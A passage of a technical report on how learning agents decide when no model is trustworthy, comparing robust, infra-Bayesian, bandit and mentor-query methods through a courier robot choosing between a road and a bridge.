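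The regret bounds also depend on the diameter of the true model, which is infinite if the robot can sink. Ortner's result therefore helps when the evidence can't identify the right model, but only if mistakes are recoverable and the true model is on the list. When the two engineers disagree about frost, the robot can try the bridge tonight and act on whichever model leads to more reward, provided a failure means losing only one parcel. If a failure sinks the robot, the choice between the models matters and the robot can't safely test them. Ortner leaves open how to design an algorithm that invents its own models or needs no explicit ones.

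### Whether an agent can lack a model altogether

If a model is anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond, an agent can easily lack one. For example, a robot that decides what to do by tossing a coin at the depot each morning predicts nothing, but it will do well only by luck or in an environment where its choice hardly matters.

A method that does better has to assume something about the world. The courier's tally of crossings assumes that p stays roughly constant. Q-learning assumes that the state includes whatever affects the future and that the agent can return to it. Even the expectation that a bridge that has held ten times will probably hold again is an assumption. The ten crossings are equally consistent with a bridge that lasts for years and one that collapses on the eleventh crossing, so the robot's preference for the first possibility comes from its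 design or earlier training.

The Bayesian guarantee on predictions holds in every possible world, so it seems to be an exception. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI need not assume the world is computable, only that the rival predictors are. But the guarantee is only that the agent will predict about as well as the best hypothesis on its list, which may itself predict poorly. The guarantee does not cover rewards, and the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume realizability.

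It is useful to take "neither model is available" to mean that the agent has no model it has good reason to trust for the decision in front of it. Such an agent can still make assumptions, because an assumption is not the same as a model. The assumption that p is constant isn't enough for the robot to decide whether to cross, and a designer can build it into a program that makes no predictions. The agent may still have good reason to trust something weaker than a model, such as that the road is safe, that p is at least 0.3, or that its owner knows the bridge.

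## Choosing by the worst case over many models

An agent that has no single model it trusts may still know that the truth lies within certain limits. Suppose an inspector can't give the courier robot a value for p but is sure that it lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The robot then has a set of models, one for each value in that range, and no grounds for assigning probabilities to them. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Several rules exist for choosing an action under it, and they lead to different choices even for a single delivery.

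### Three rules for one delivery

Suppose the robot has one parcel to deliver and the bridge is the recoverable one. The road earns 6, and the bridge earns 10p on average, which is between 4 and 9.

| Action | Average reward if p = 0.4 | Average reward if p = 0.9 | Worst average | Largest regret | Average over a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Bridge | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6.5 |

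Maximin means choosing the action whose worst admissible outcome is best. Here, an action's outcomes are its average rewards for each p in the range. The road's worst average reward is 6 and the bridge's is 4, so the robot takes the road.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the true p. If the robot takes the road and p is 0.9, it earns 3 less than it could have. If it takes the bridge and p is 0.4, it earns 2 less. The bridge has the smaller regret, so the robot takes it.

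The agent can reduce its worst-case regret further by randomising. If it crosses with probability q, its expected regret is 3(1 − q) when p is 0.9 and 2q when p is 0.4. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.6, where both are 1.2. Randomising doesn't help under maximin, because any chance of crossing brings the worst-case average below 6.

A Bayesian robot with a uniform prior treats every value in the range as equally likely. It expects p to be 0.65, so it values the bridge at 6.5 and crosses.

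### The case for each rule

The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions around the worst case in the 1940s. Its appeal is that it guarantees a minimum payoff without anyone having to defend a probability. The robot earns 6 on the road whatever p is. The rule makes most sense when a shortfall would be ruinous, or when an opponent can choose p. However, it ignores everything except the worst case. If p could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.99, maximin would still take the road, giving up as much as 3.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

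Leonard Savage suggested minimising the largest regret in 1951. This rule counts missed opportunities as well as losses, so with a range of 0.59 to 0.99 the robot takes the bridge. The rule's weakness is that the choice can depend on an option the robot doesn't take. Suppose there is also a ferry that does well only when the river is high, which is also when the bridge is weak. The ferry earns 8 if p is 0.4 and nothing if p is 0.9. The bridge's largest regret rises from 2 to 4, because the ferry earns 4 more than the bridge at p = 0.4. The road's largest regret stays at 3, and the ferry's is 9. The robot therefore switches from the bridge to the road because of a ferry it won't use.

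The argument for a prior is that it takes account of the whole range and gives the best result on average, if the weights are right. But the meaning of "equally likely" depends on which quantity is used. Instead of p, the inspector might have reported the average number of attempts per successful crossing, 1/p, which lies between 1.11 and 2.5. A robot that treats every value of 1/p as equally likely expects p to be 0.584, so it values the bridge at 5.84 and takes the road. Savage, who developed the standard theory of deciding by subjective probability, wrote in a 1957 letter that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, but "I despair of finding one" (quoted in Hansen and Sargent, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*).

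### Robust Markov decision processes

When the robot has several deliveries to make, the worst case has to enter its planning. A robust Markov decision process replaces the transition function with a set of them. For each state s and action a there is a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ min [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

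where the minimum is over every T in U(s, a). If the reward depends on the outcome, as it does on the bridge, the minimum covers the reward too. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the theory in 2005. Value iteration still works, with a minimum taken inside each maximum. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that such a problem is equivalent to a game between two players, in which one picks the action and the other picks the distribution.

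In the irreversible bridge example, suppose γ = 0.9, deliveries are unlimited and p is between 0.9 and 0.95. The opponent always picks 0.9, because a lower p is worse for both the current parcel and the robot's survival. The robot therefore takes the road, which is worth 60. If p is really 0.95, the robot gets 5.5 less than it would by always taking the bridge. If p is 0.9, always taking the bridge would lose it 12.6 relative to the road, so the road is also the minimax-regret choice between these two policies.

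The equation can be too pessimistic because it lets the opponent choose afresh at every step. Suppose the courier can earn 10 by going out over a bridge and coming back by ferry. At high water, the bridge holds with probability 0.6 and the ferry runs with probability 0.9. At low water, these probabilities are swapped. The round trip succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 at either level, so it is worth 5.4, ignoring discounting. But the robust equation uses 0.6 for both legs and gives a value of 3.6, as if the river could be high on the way out and low on the way back. A courier relying on that value would turn down the trip for a job worth 5. Assuming that the river level stays the same throughout the trip avoids this mistake, but generally makes the planning problem much harder to solve.

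Someone also has to supply the sets of environments. According to Appel and Kosoy, in most research on learning in robust decision processes, researchers train the agent in a simulator and then take the set to be every environment within a certain distance of it. This works only if the simulator is accurate enough.

### When every model is an approximation

Hansen and Sargent distinguish three things an agent may not know. Risk means knowing the probabilities but not the outcome, as when p is 0.7 and the next crossing may fail. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give each of several models, such as one engineer's 0.7 and another's 0.8. Misspecification means the models may be wrong in ways nobody has described. Maximin over the two engineers' figures deals with ambiguity, but it assumes one engineer is right.

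Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They call the models that people have reasons for, such as the engineers' figures or rival climate models, structured models. All other probability distributions are unstructured models, which serve only to test how badly a decision could turn out if the structured ones are wrong. In the simplest version, the value of an action is the minimum, over every possible p, of

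average reward under p + λ × (distance from p to the nearest structured model)

The distance is relative entropy, which is larger the easier it is to tell the two distributions apart from data. A distant p therefore affects the decision only if it is very bad for the robot. A small λ penalizes distance only lightly, which represents great fear that the models are wrong. With an infinite λ, only the structured models count, and the rule becomes ordinary maximin over them.

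The table gives the bridge's value for a single delivery, calculated from each engineer's figure. The robot compares the lower value with the road's certain value of 6.

| λ | Starting from 0.7 | Starting from 0.8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 7.00 | 8.00 | Bridge |
| 20 | 6.44 | 7.56 | Bridge |
| 10 | 5.84 | 7.05 | Road |
| 5 | 4.65 | 5.88 | Road |

At λ = 10, for example, the worst p is about 0.46, which gives an average reward of 4.62. Its distance from 0.7 adds a penalty of 1.22, for a total of 5.84, so the robot turns down the bridge even though both engineers think it is the better route.

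Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from conditions on two rankings. The first ranks one action above another only if it is better under every structured model, after the allowance for error. This leaves many pairs of actions unranked. The second ranks every pair, and it places a certain action above an uncertain one unless the first ranking puts the uncertain one ahead. At λ = 10, the engineers' models give the uncertain action values of 7.05 and 5.84. Only 7.05 is above the road's value of 6, so the robot takes the road.

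The theory takes the set of structured models as given. The entropy version also doesn't protect against events that all the structured models rule out, because the distance to any distribution that allows them is infinite. For example, if every engineer assumes that the bridge can't be stolen, the robot won't take theft into account, however strongly it guards against errors in their models.

### Letting the evidence set the level of concern

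Somebody still has to choose λ. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, ties it to how well the models have explained the past. His agent updates the probabilities of its structured models by Bayes' rule, makes the cautious calculation for each, and averages the results. Its level of concern, which corresponds to 1/λ above, is

LLR / (c t)

where t is the number of observations and c is a constant. LLR, the log-likelihood ratio, is the logarithm of how many times more probable the record is under the best-fitting unrestricted distribution than under the best structured model.

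This would help the robot that considered only p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 when the truth was 0.55. After 55 successes in 100 crossings, it was almost certain that p = 0.8 and took the wrong route. But p = 0.55 makes that record about eight million times as probable as p = 0.8 does, so LLR is 15.9, or 0.159 per crossing. With c = 0.5, the concern is 0.32 and the bridge's value falls from 8 to about 4.6, so the robot correctly takes the road. If 80 of the 100 crossings had succeeded, LLR would have been zero and the robot would have crossed the bridge.

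Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule has both of two properties in the problems it covers. The agent's long-run average is at least about what it could have guaranteed against every outcome, which for the courier is the road's 6. If one of its models is right or nearly right, the agent also does about as well as the best action. A plain Bayesian can lack the first property, as the robot with two hypotheses did when it took the bridge for an average of 5.5 instead of the road for 6. An agent that always applies maximin to its models can lack the second.

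If concern grows faster or more slowly than the average LLR, it fails one of the tests in some problems. Lanzani describes overly demanding agents, who treat a short run of surprises as proof that their models are useless and gradually become extremely cautious, and lenient ones, who attribute surprises to luck and end up behaving like the plain Bayesian. Even an agent between these extremes may never settle on one action. A cautious action with predictable results lowers its concern until it tries something bolder, and when its models explain the new results badly, it becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain swings in monetary policy.

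The right c differs from one problem to another. The proof also requires a single model to fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes problems where the agent learns about an action only by taking it. The courier qualifies only if it hears about other robots' crossings every day, including the days it takes the road. (Lanzani reports that an extension covers the excluded problems for sufficiently patient agents.)

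### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism builds worst-case reasoning into the hypotheses themselves. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) for agents whose environment is too complex to appear on their list of hypotheses. The same difficulty motivates Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). An agent in this position can't expect to learn the whole truth about its environment, but it may learn some property of it. Diffractor and Kosoy give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, so it predicts half of the bits and makes no prediction about the rest.

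An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis, but it can give the hypotheses ordinary probabilities and average the worst-case values. Suppose the courier robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the bridge is in good repair, with p between 0.7 and 0.9, and a 30% chance that it is in bad repair, with p between 0.4 and 0.6. The bridge's value is then 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1, and the robot crosses. Maximin over both ranges together is more pessimistic. The bridge's value would be 4, and the robot would take the road.

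### Why ruled-out branches still count

Sets of hypotheses make learning harder to define. The obvious method is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, but an agent that does this can end up abandoning its own best plan. Diffractor and Kosoy show why with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin, the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails", and it receives a reward. There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

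- In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. It must still choose what to say when the coin lands heads. The table gives each plan's expected reward, calculated before the toss, with the contribution from tails first.

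| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads and the agent forgets about the other branch. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to stick to its plan.

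Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping the value of the branch that didn't happen. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ with a scale λ (unrelated to the λ above) and an offset b. It assigns to a reward function f the value

λ E[f] + b

where E[f] is the average of f under μ. When the agent observes something, it removes the branches that are now impossible from the distribution and adds their expected reward to b. It then rescales the whole set. After heads, COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS one of 0.25 before rescaling, and the calculation gives the same answer as before the toss. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action and makes no difference, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

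### What the regret bounds guarantee

Appel and Kosoy study how well an agent can learn when its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. In each round the agent acts, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis specifies a set of possible distributions over observations for each action. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the action taken. The environment can change from round to round and can respond to what the agent did earlier.

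Their benchmark is the maximin value of a true hypothesis, meaning the average reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew only that the hypothesis was true. Suppose the courier's hypotheses are "p is always at least 0.4", "p is always at least 0.5" and so on up to 0.9, and p actually varies between 0.8 and 0.85. All the hypotheses up to 0.8 are true, and the strongest of them guarantees 8 per delivery. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis must therefore average close to 8 or more per delivery, even though it didn't know at the start which hypotheses were true. If p varies between 0.4 and 0.9 instead, the benchmark is the road's 6, and the agent has no guarantee of earning more on the days when the bridge is sound.

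Research on hostile environments usually compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that rules out this benchmark for robust decision processes in general, because in some of them the agent's regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

For robust decision processes with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, they prove that some algorithm has a regret after T episodes of at most the order of

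H √(S³ A T)

apart from logarithmic factors and given a limit on expected rewards. Like UCRL2's bound, it grows with the square root of time, whereas the best earlier bound for this problem grew with T to the power 2/3.

The algorithm makes its predictions with a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money if it is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning, and the predictions must come to agree with the true hypotheses. Without another bettor, the predicted reward could still be too high. If the true hypothesis is "p is at least 0.7" and p is really 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis. The market therefore includes a pessimist, which profits whenever the predicted reward is too high.

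These guarantees limit how much experience the agent needs, not how much computation. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one with a similar bound exists. The bound is also for a setting where every episode starts afresh, so it doesn't apply to a robot that a failed crossing permanently disables.

### The first implementation

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. As a check, they gave it a single hypothesis with ordinary probabilities, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

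They then had the agent choose between two options, called arms, with random rewards. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range sometimes chose the first arm, whose average could be as low as 0.3. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, so the result shows only that a bad prior can lead to a bad choice.

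The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has guessed what the agent will do. A transparent box contains a reward of 1. An opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But it knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared whole policies in this way would have done as well.

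In the most informative test, the agent chose between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a safe world, there were no other rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm was a trap, with a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, but the Bayesian agents did. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

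| Worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
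| 99% safe | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. The tradeoff was a regret of 39.6 in the safe worlds. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent chose that arm 99 times.

The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior were easy to beat. The figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which makes the average loss from pulling the trapped arm 9.6. A greedy Bayesian that knew which arm normally gave the higher reward would then avoid the trapped arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%, since 0.04 × 9.6 = 0.96 × 0.4. The experiment therefore supports the worst-case rule only against a prior that nearly rules out the danger. It didn't test moderately cautious priors.

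All these problems are stateless, meaning that every round presents the same choice whatever the agent did before, even if it lost 1,000. The agent never has to plan. It cannot handle the irreversible bridge or a robust decision process with changing states. It also needs a small set of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and a separately programmed description of each type of environment. Aryal and colleagues say that work on multi-step decisions has begun.

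### Whether worst-case rules are too timid

Any action could end in disaster. If lightning could destroy the robot on either route, both routes have a worst case of 0, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Defenders of worst-case rules reply that the set of models need not include every imaginable one. A hypothesis can cap the chance of lightning at one in a million and leave everything else uncertain. An agent that learns this cap can use it in planning, and Appel and Kosoy's bounds show that such learning is possible in principle.

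The agent needs evidence to learn it, though, and a robot that stays off the bridge gets none unless someone else, such as a mentor, supplies it. The 99 bad choices in the safe worlds show how much harm this can do. By the medians in the table, the cautious agent lost about 39 more than the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior in safe worlds and 600 less in risky ones, so caution would be better on average if more than roughly 6% of worlds were risky. But judging whether that many are risky requires a probability estimate, which the agent was supposed to do without.

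### How much depends on the set

Moving one end of the range can reverse the decision. For a single delivery, a robot using maximin takes the road if the inspector's lower limit is 0.59 and the bridge if it is 0.61. Under minimax regret without randomising, the robot takes the bridge if the midpoint of the range is above 0.6, so it crosses with a range of 0.4 to 0.9 but not with one of 0.3 to 0.85.

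A Bayesian's choice depends on the prior just as much as a maximin choice depends on the range, and a range is a weaker claim than a prior. Anyone whose prior lies entirely between 0.4 and 0.9 accepts the range, whatever the shape of the prior. The dependence on the range is also easy to inspect, since the owner of a maximin robot only has to ask whether p could be below 0.6. Penalising models for their distance from the set, as Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues do, removes the set's sharp edge, but the decision then depends on λ. Lanzani sets λ by measurement, but c must still be chosen.

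### Whether the set is itself a model

An agent that uses a worst-case rule still has to trust its set of models. The claim that p is between 0.4 and 0.9 is a prediction about how the bridge will respond, so the set is itself a model by this report's definition. If the true p is 0.3, a robot that chose the bridge by minimax regret has a regret of 3, although the largest it allowed for was 2.

Using a set of models lets an agent act on less knowledge. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move when it pushes them, but can't put probabilities on what the people around it will do. It can describe the objects with probabilities and the people with a set of possibilities, so it doesn't have to assign probabilities it can't justify. A statement such as "nobody in the house can walk through walls" is much easier to get right than a forecast of where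 everyone will be at noon.

However, an agent that claims less about its environment can guarantee less. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the maximin choice is to pick between the two bridges by tossing a coin, and the robot still sinks half the time.

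## Acting on feedback, asking for help and declining to act

An agent that trusts no model or set of models can still learn from the rewards it receives, ask someone who knows more, or choose not to act. A courier robot that works this way doesn't need to know why a bridge fails, but it needs a substitute for that knowledge, such as chances to fail and try again, a competent mentor (a person or trusted policy it can ask what to do), or a safe way to do nothing.

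### Averaging the payoffs

The robot that considered only p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 became almost certain of 0.8 when the truth was 0.55, and it kept crossing a bridge that was worse than the road. A simpler robot avoids this mistake because it doesn't use hypotheses about the bridge. It records the average payoff of each route, sends nine deliveries out of ten by the route with the higher average, and sends the tenth by the other. In the long run the recoverable bridge averages 5.5 and the road 6, so the robot ends up sending most deliveries by road.

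The method is slow when the routes are close in value. After 100 crossings, there is still about a 13% chance that the bridge's average is above 6. After 1,000 crossings, the chance is below 1 in 1,000. Because the robot keeps testing, it sends one delivery in ten over a bridge that yields 0.5 less. It therefore loses 0.05 per delivery on average, while the robot that always crosses loses 0.5. The testing robot can reduce its loss by testing less and less often.

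An average of past payoffs is useful only if future payoffs resemble them. A thief who had read the robot's program could also rob it every time.

### Exp3

In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire presented an algorithm for rewards that may follow any pattern at all. They called it Exp3. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

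1. The agent gives each action a weight of 1.
2. It picks an action at random. It splits a small share η of the probability equally among the actions, and divides the rest in proportion to their weights.
3. It divides the reward it receives by the probability with which it picked that action. Call the result x̂.
4. It multiplies the weight of that action by e^(ηx̂/K) and goes back to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the robot starts with equal weights, so it crosses the bridge with probability 0.5. If the crossing succeeds, the reward is 1 on this scale, x̂ is 1/0.5 = 2, and the bridge's weight rises by about 11%. If the bridge later does badly and its probability falls to the minimum of 0.05, x̂ for a success is 1/0.05 = 20, and the weight is multiplied by 2.7. Dividing the reward by the probability makes up for how seldom the robot sees the reward from a neglected route, and lets it detect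 when a bad route becomes good.

With a suitable η, the expected regret after T steps, compared with the best single action for the whole period, is at most

2.63 √(T K ln K)

For the courier's two routes, with rewards back on the 0 to 10 scale, the bound is about 3,100 over 10,000 deliveries, or 0.31 per delivery. Over a million deliveries it is about 31,000, or 0.03 per delivery. The bound is weak for short periods. If the bridge averages 5.5, a robot that always crossed it would stay within the bound for about the first 3,800 deliveries.

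The benchmark is also modest, because it is only what the robot would earn by always taking the better of the two routes. Suppose the bridge holds for the first 5,000 deliveries and fails on the next 5,000. Always taking the road would earn 60,000 and always taking the bridge 50,000, so Exp3 earns at least about 56,900 on average. A robot that switched from the bridge to the road at the right moment would earn 80,000.

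### Why a permanent loss may not count

Regret, the measure used for Exp3, compares the robot's reward with what another route would have given on the same days. This comparison makes sense if the robot's choices don't affect later rewards. If they do, the robot can have almost no regret and still do badly.

For example, if the keeper maintains the bridge only when the robot usually crosses it, a robot that stays on the road earns 6 per delivery and has zero regret, even though it could have earned 9 by crossing regularly.

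The irreversible bridge is worse. Suppose the robot takes the road twice and then sinks on the third of 1,000 deliveries. It earns 6 less that day than it would have on the road. On every later day both routes pay nothing because the robot is in the river, so its regret stays at 6, or 0.006 per delivery, even though its owner has lost 5,988 compared with taking the road every time.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that researchers usually measure regret in online learning, where an agent has to perform well while it learns, by judging the best policy on the same sequence of situations the agent met. They do this even though those situations may depend on the agent's earlier actions. Hutter's proposal to compare choices from the same history has the same effect.

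They use a stricter measure, the robot's chance of completing every delivery without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances for each delivery. A risk of only 0.1% per delivery leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 deliveries. The total risk over the whole period therefore has to approach zero, and it is not enough for the average risk to become small.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

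In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that earns nearly as much as a mentor even when mistakes are permanent. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and never observes its rewards. It learns only from the mentor, who shows it what he would do in its present state. At each step the agent does the following:

1. A default learner proposes an action. The learner can be a weighted vote among candidate policies, in which a policy loses weight when it disagrees with the mentor.
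2. The agent looks through the mentor's past answers for a similar state in which he chose that same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. Occasionally it asks the mentor anyway, to train the default learner.
4. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, does what he would do, and stores his answer.

Suppose the mentor crossed the bridge when the river was 1.00 metres deep, and the robot treats depths within 10 centimetres of each other as similar. If the default learner proposes crossing at 1.05 metres, the robot crosses, but at 2.40 metres it asks for help first.

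This works only if knowledge transfers between similar states, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. In its basic form, it requires that using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.2 per metre, advice from a depth 5 centimetres away adds at most one percentage point of risk. The assumption can fail if the state is described poorly. In Plaut and colleagues' X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, treating size as an ordinary number would make two very different cases look alike.

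The mentor's policy must also be among the candidates, and the set of candidates must not be so rich that it could fit any pattern of answers. The first condition is a form of realizability about the mentor instead of the world. The robot needs a correct hypothesis about what its mentor would do, but not about the bridge. Some such condition is unavoidable, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

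### What the guarantee costs

Under these assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the agent's average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. The regret is a fair measure of permanent losses, because the agent and the mentor each start from the same state and then follow their own paths. A robot that sinks while its mentor stays on the road loses everything the mentor goes on to earn.

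The one-dimensional case shows where the formula comes from. Over a million steps, the agent treats two states as similar if they are within 0.001 of each other, and it makes about 32,000 extra checks with the mentor, or one every 32 steps. An error in the default learner's policy therefore lasts for about 32 steps before a check exposes it. Each wrong action happens close to a state where the mentor did the same thing, so with L = 1 it adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Over 32 steps, the added risk totals about 0.03. A catastrophe loses at most the reward of the whole run, which is a million if each step earns up to 1. The expected loss is therefore about 32,000, or a million to the power 3/4.

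The number of answers needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Ten evenly spaced answers might cover every river depth, but depth and wind together take 100, and five such features take 100,000. The table leaves out the formula's constants, so it shows only how fast the number rises.

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps with a question | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
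| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely better than linear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a record of earlier situations so it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking for help.

### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

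*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that also has a mentor but uses models of the world to decide when to ask for help. The agent updates the probabilities of its models by Bayes' rule, then selects the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It applies maximin to this set, following the policy whose worst case across the selected models is best.

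Suppose the courier has one delivery to make and gives a probability of 60% to p = 0.9, 30% to p = 0.7, 8% to p = 0.5 and 2% to p = 0.1. With β = 0.85, it only has to consider the first two models, because their probabilities add up to 90%. The bridge is worth 7 under the worse of the two, so the courier crosses it. With β = 0.95, the courier also has to include p = 0.5, under which the bridge is worth 5, so it takes the road.

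Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor might do much better. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the cautious courier draws p = 0.9 and a mentor who crosses. On a scale of 0 to 1, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the courier's worst-case value is 0.6. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, one of the paper's examples, the courier asks with probability 0.15. The agent also asks whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

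Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent can eventually expect at least as much reward as the mentor would get from the same point, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. The agent sometimes does better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent comes to favour the one with the higher reward. However, the comparison starts from the agent's present situation, so a robot that had already sunk would also match its mentor, who could do no better from there.

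Their safety theorem addresses that gap. It covers any event that has never happened, such as a crossing on ice, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it, so nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. For each one, the agent's list includes a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence can separate the two models before the event, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the set, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

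The probability that the agent ever causes the event without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the twin's prior as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this probability below 5% requires β to be at least 0.99995. The theorem doesn't distinguish bad events from good ones, so the agent will probably leave harmless new things to the mentor as well.

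All this depends on the agent's class of models containing the true world and its class of policies containing the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter note that a class containing everything a computer could simulate would make the first assumption harmless, but then nobody could carry out the calculation. With a small class, the agent can make the same error as any other Bayesian. The robot with two hypotheses gave p = 0.2 a probability of about one in a million after its trial, so it would drop that model unless β was above 0.999999. Without that model, it would value the bridge at 8 and cross without asking for help, whereas the robot that averaged its payoffs would have taken the road.

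Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds, and its guarantee includes a rate, but it needs a reliable measure of similarity between states. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need this measure, but its performance results hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long that takes.

### Declining to act without a mentor

If nobody is there to ask, an agent may still be able to decline to act, for example by leaving the parcel at the depot. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

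The limit on change gives the robot some protection. Suppose crossing at the usual river depth is worth 0.5, and that value can fall by at most 1 for each metre of difference in depth. At 0.4 metres above the usual depth, crossing is still worth at least 0.1. At 3 metres above, it could be worth as little as −2.5.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very unusual situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first turn can have infinite expected regret from that one action. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent can't tell a world where acting is always good from one where it is disastrous, and abstaining gives it no information. In that case, no algorithm can bring its average regret to zero in both worlds.

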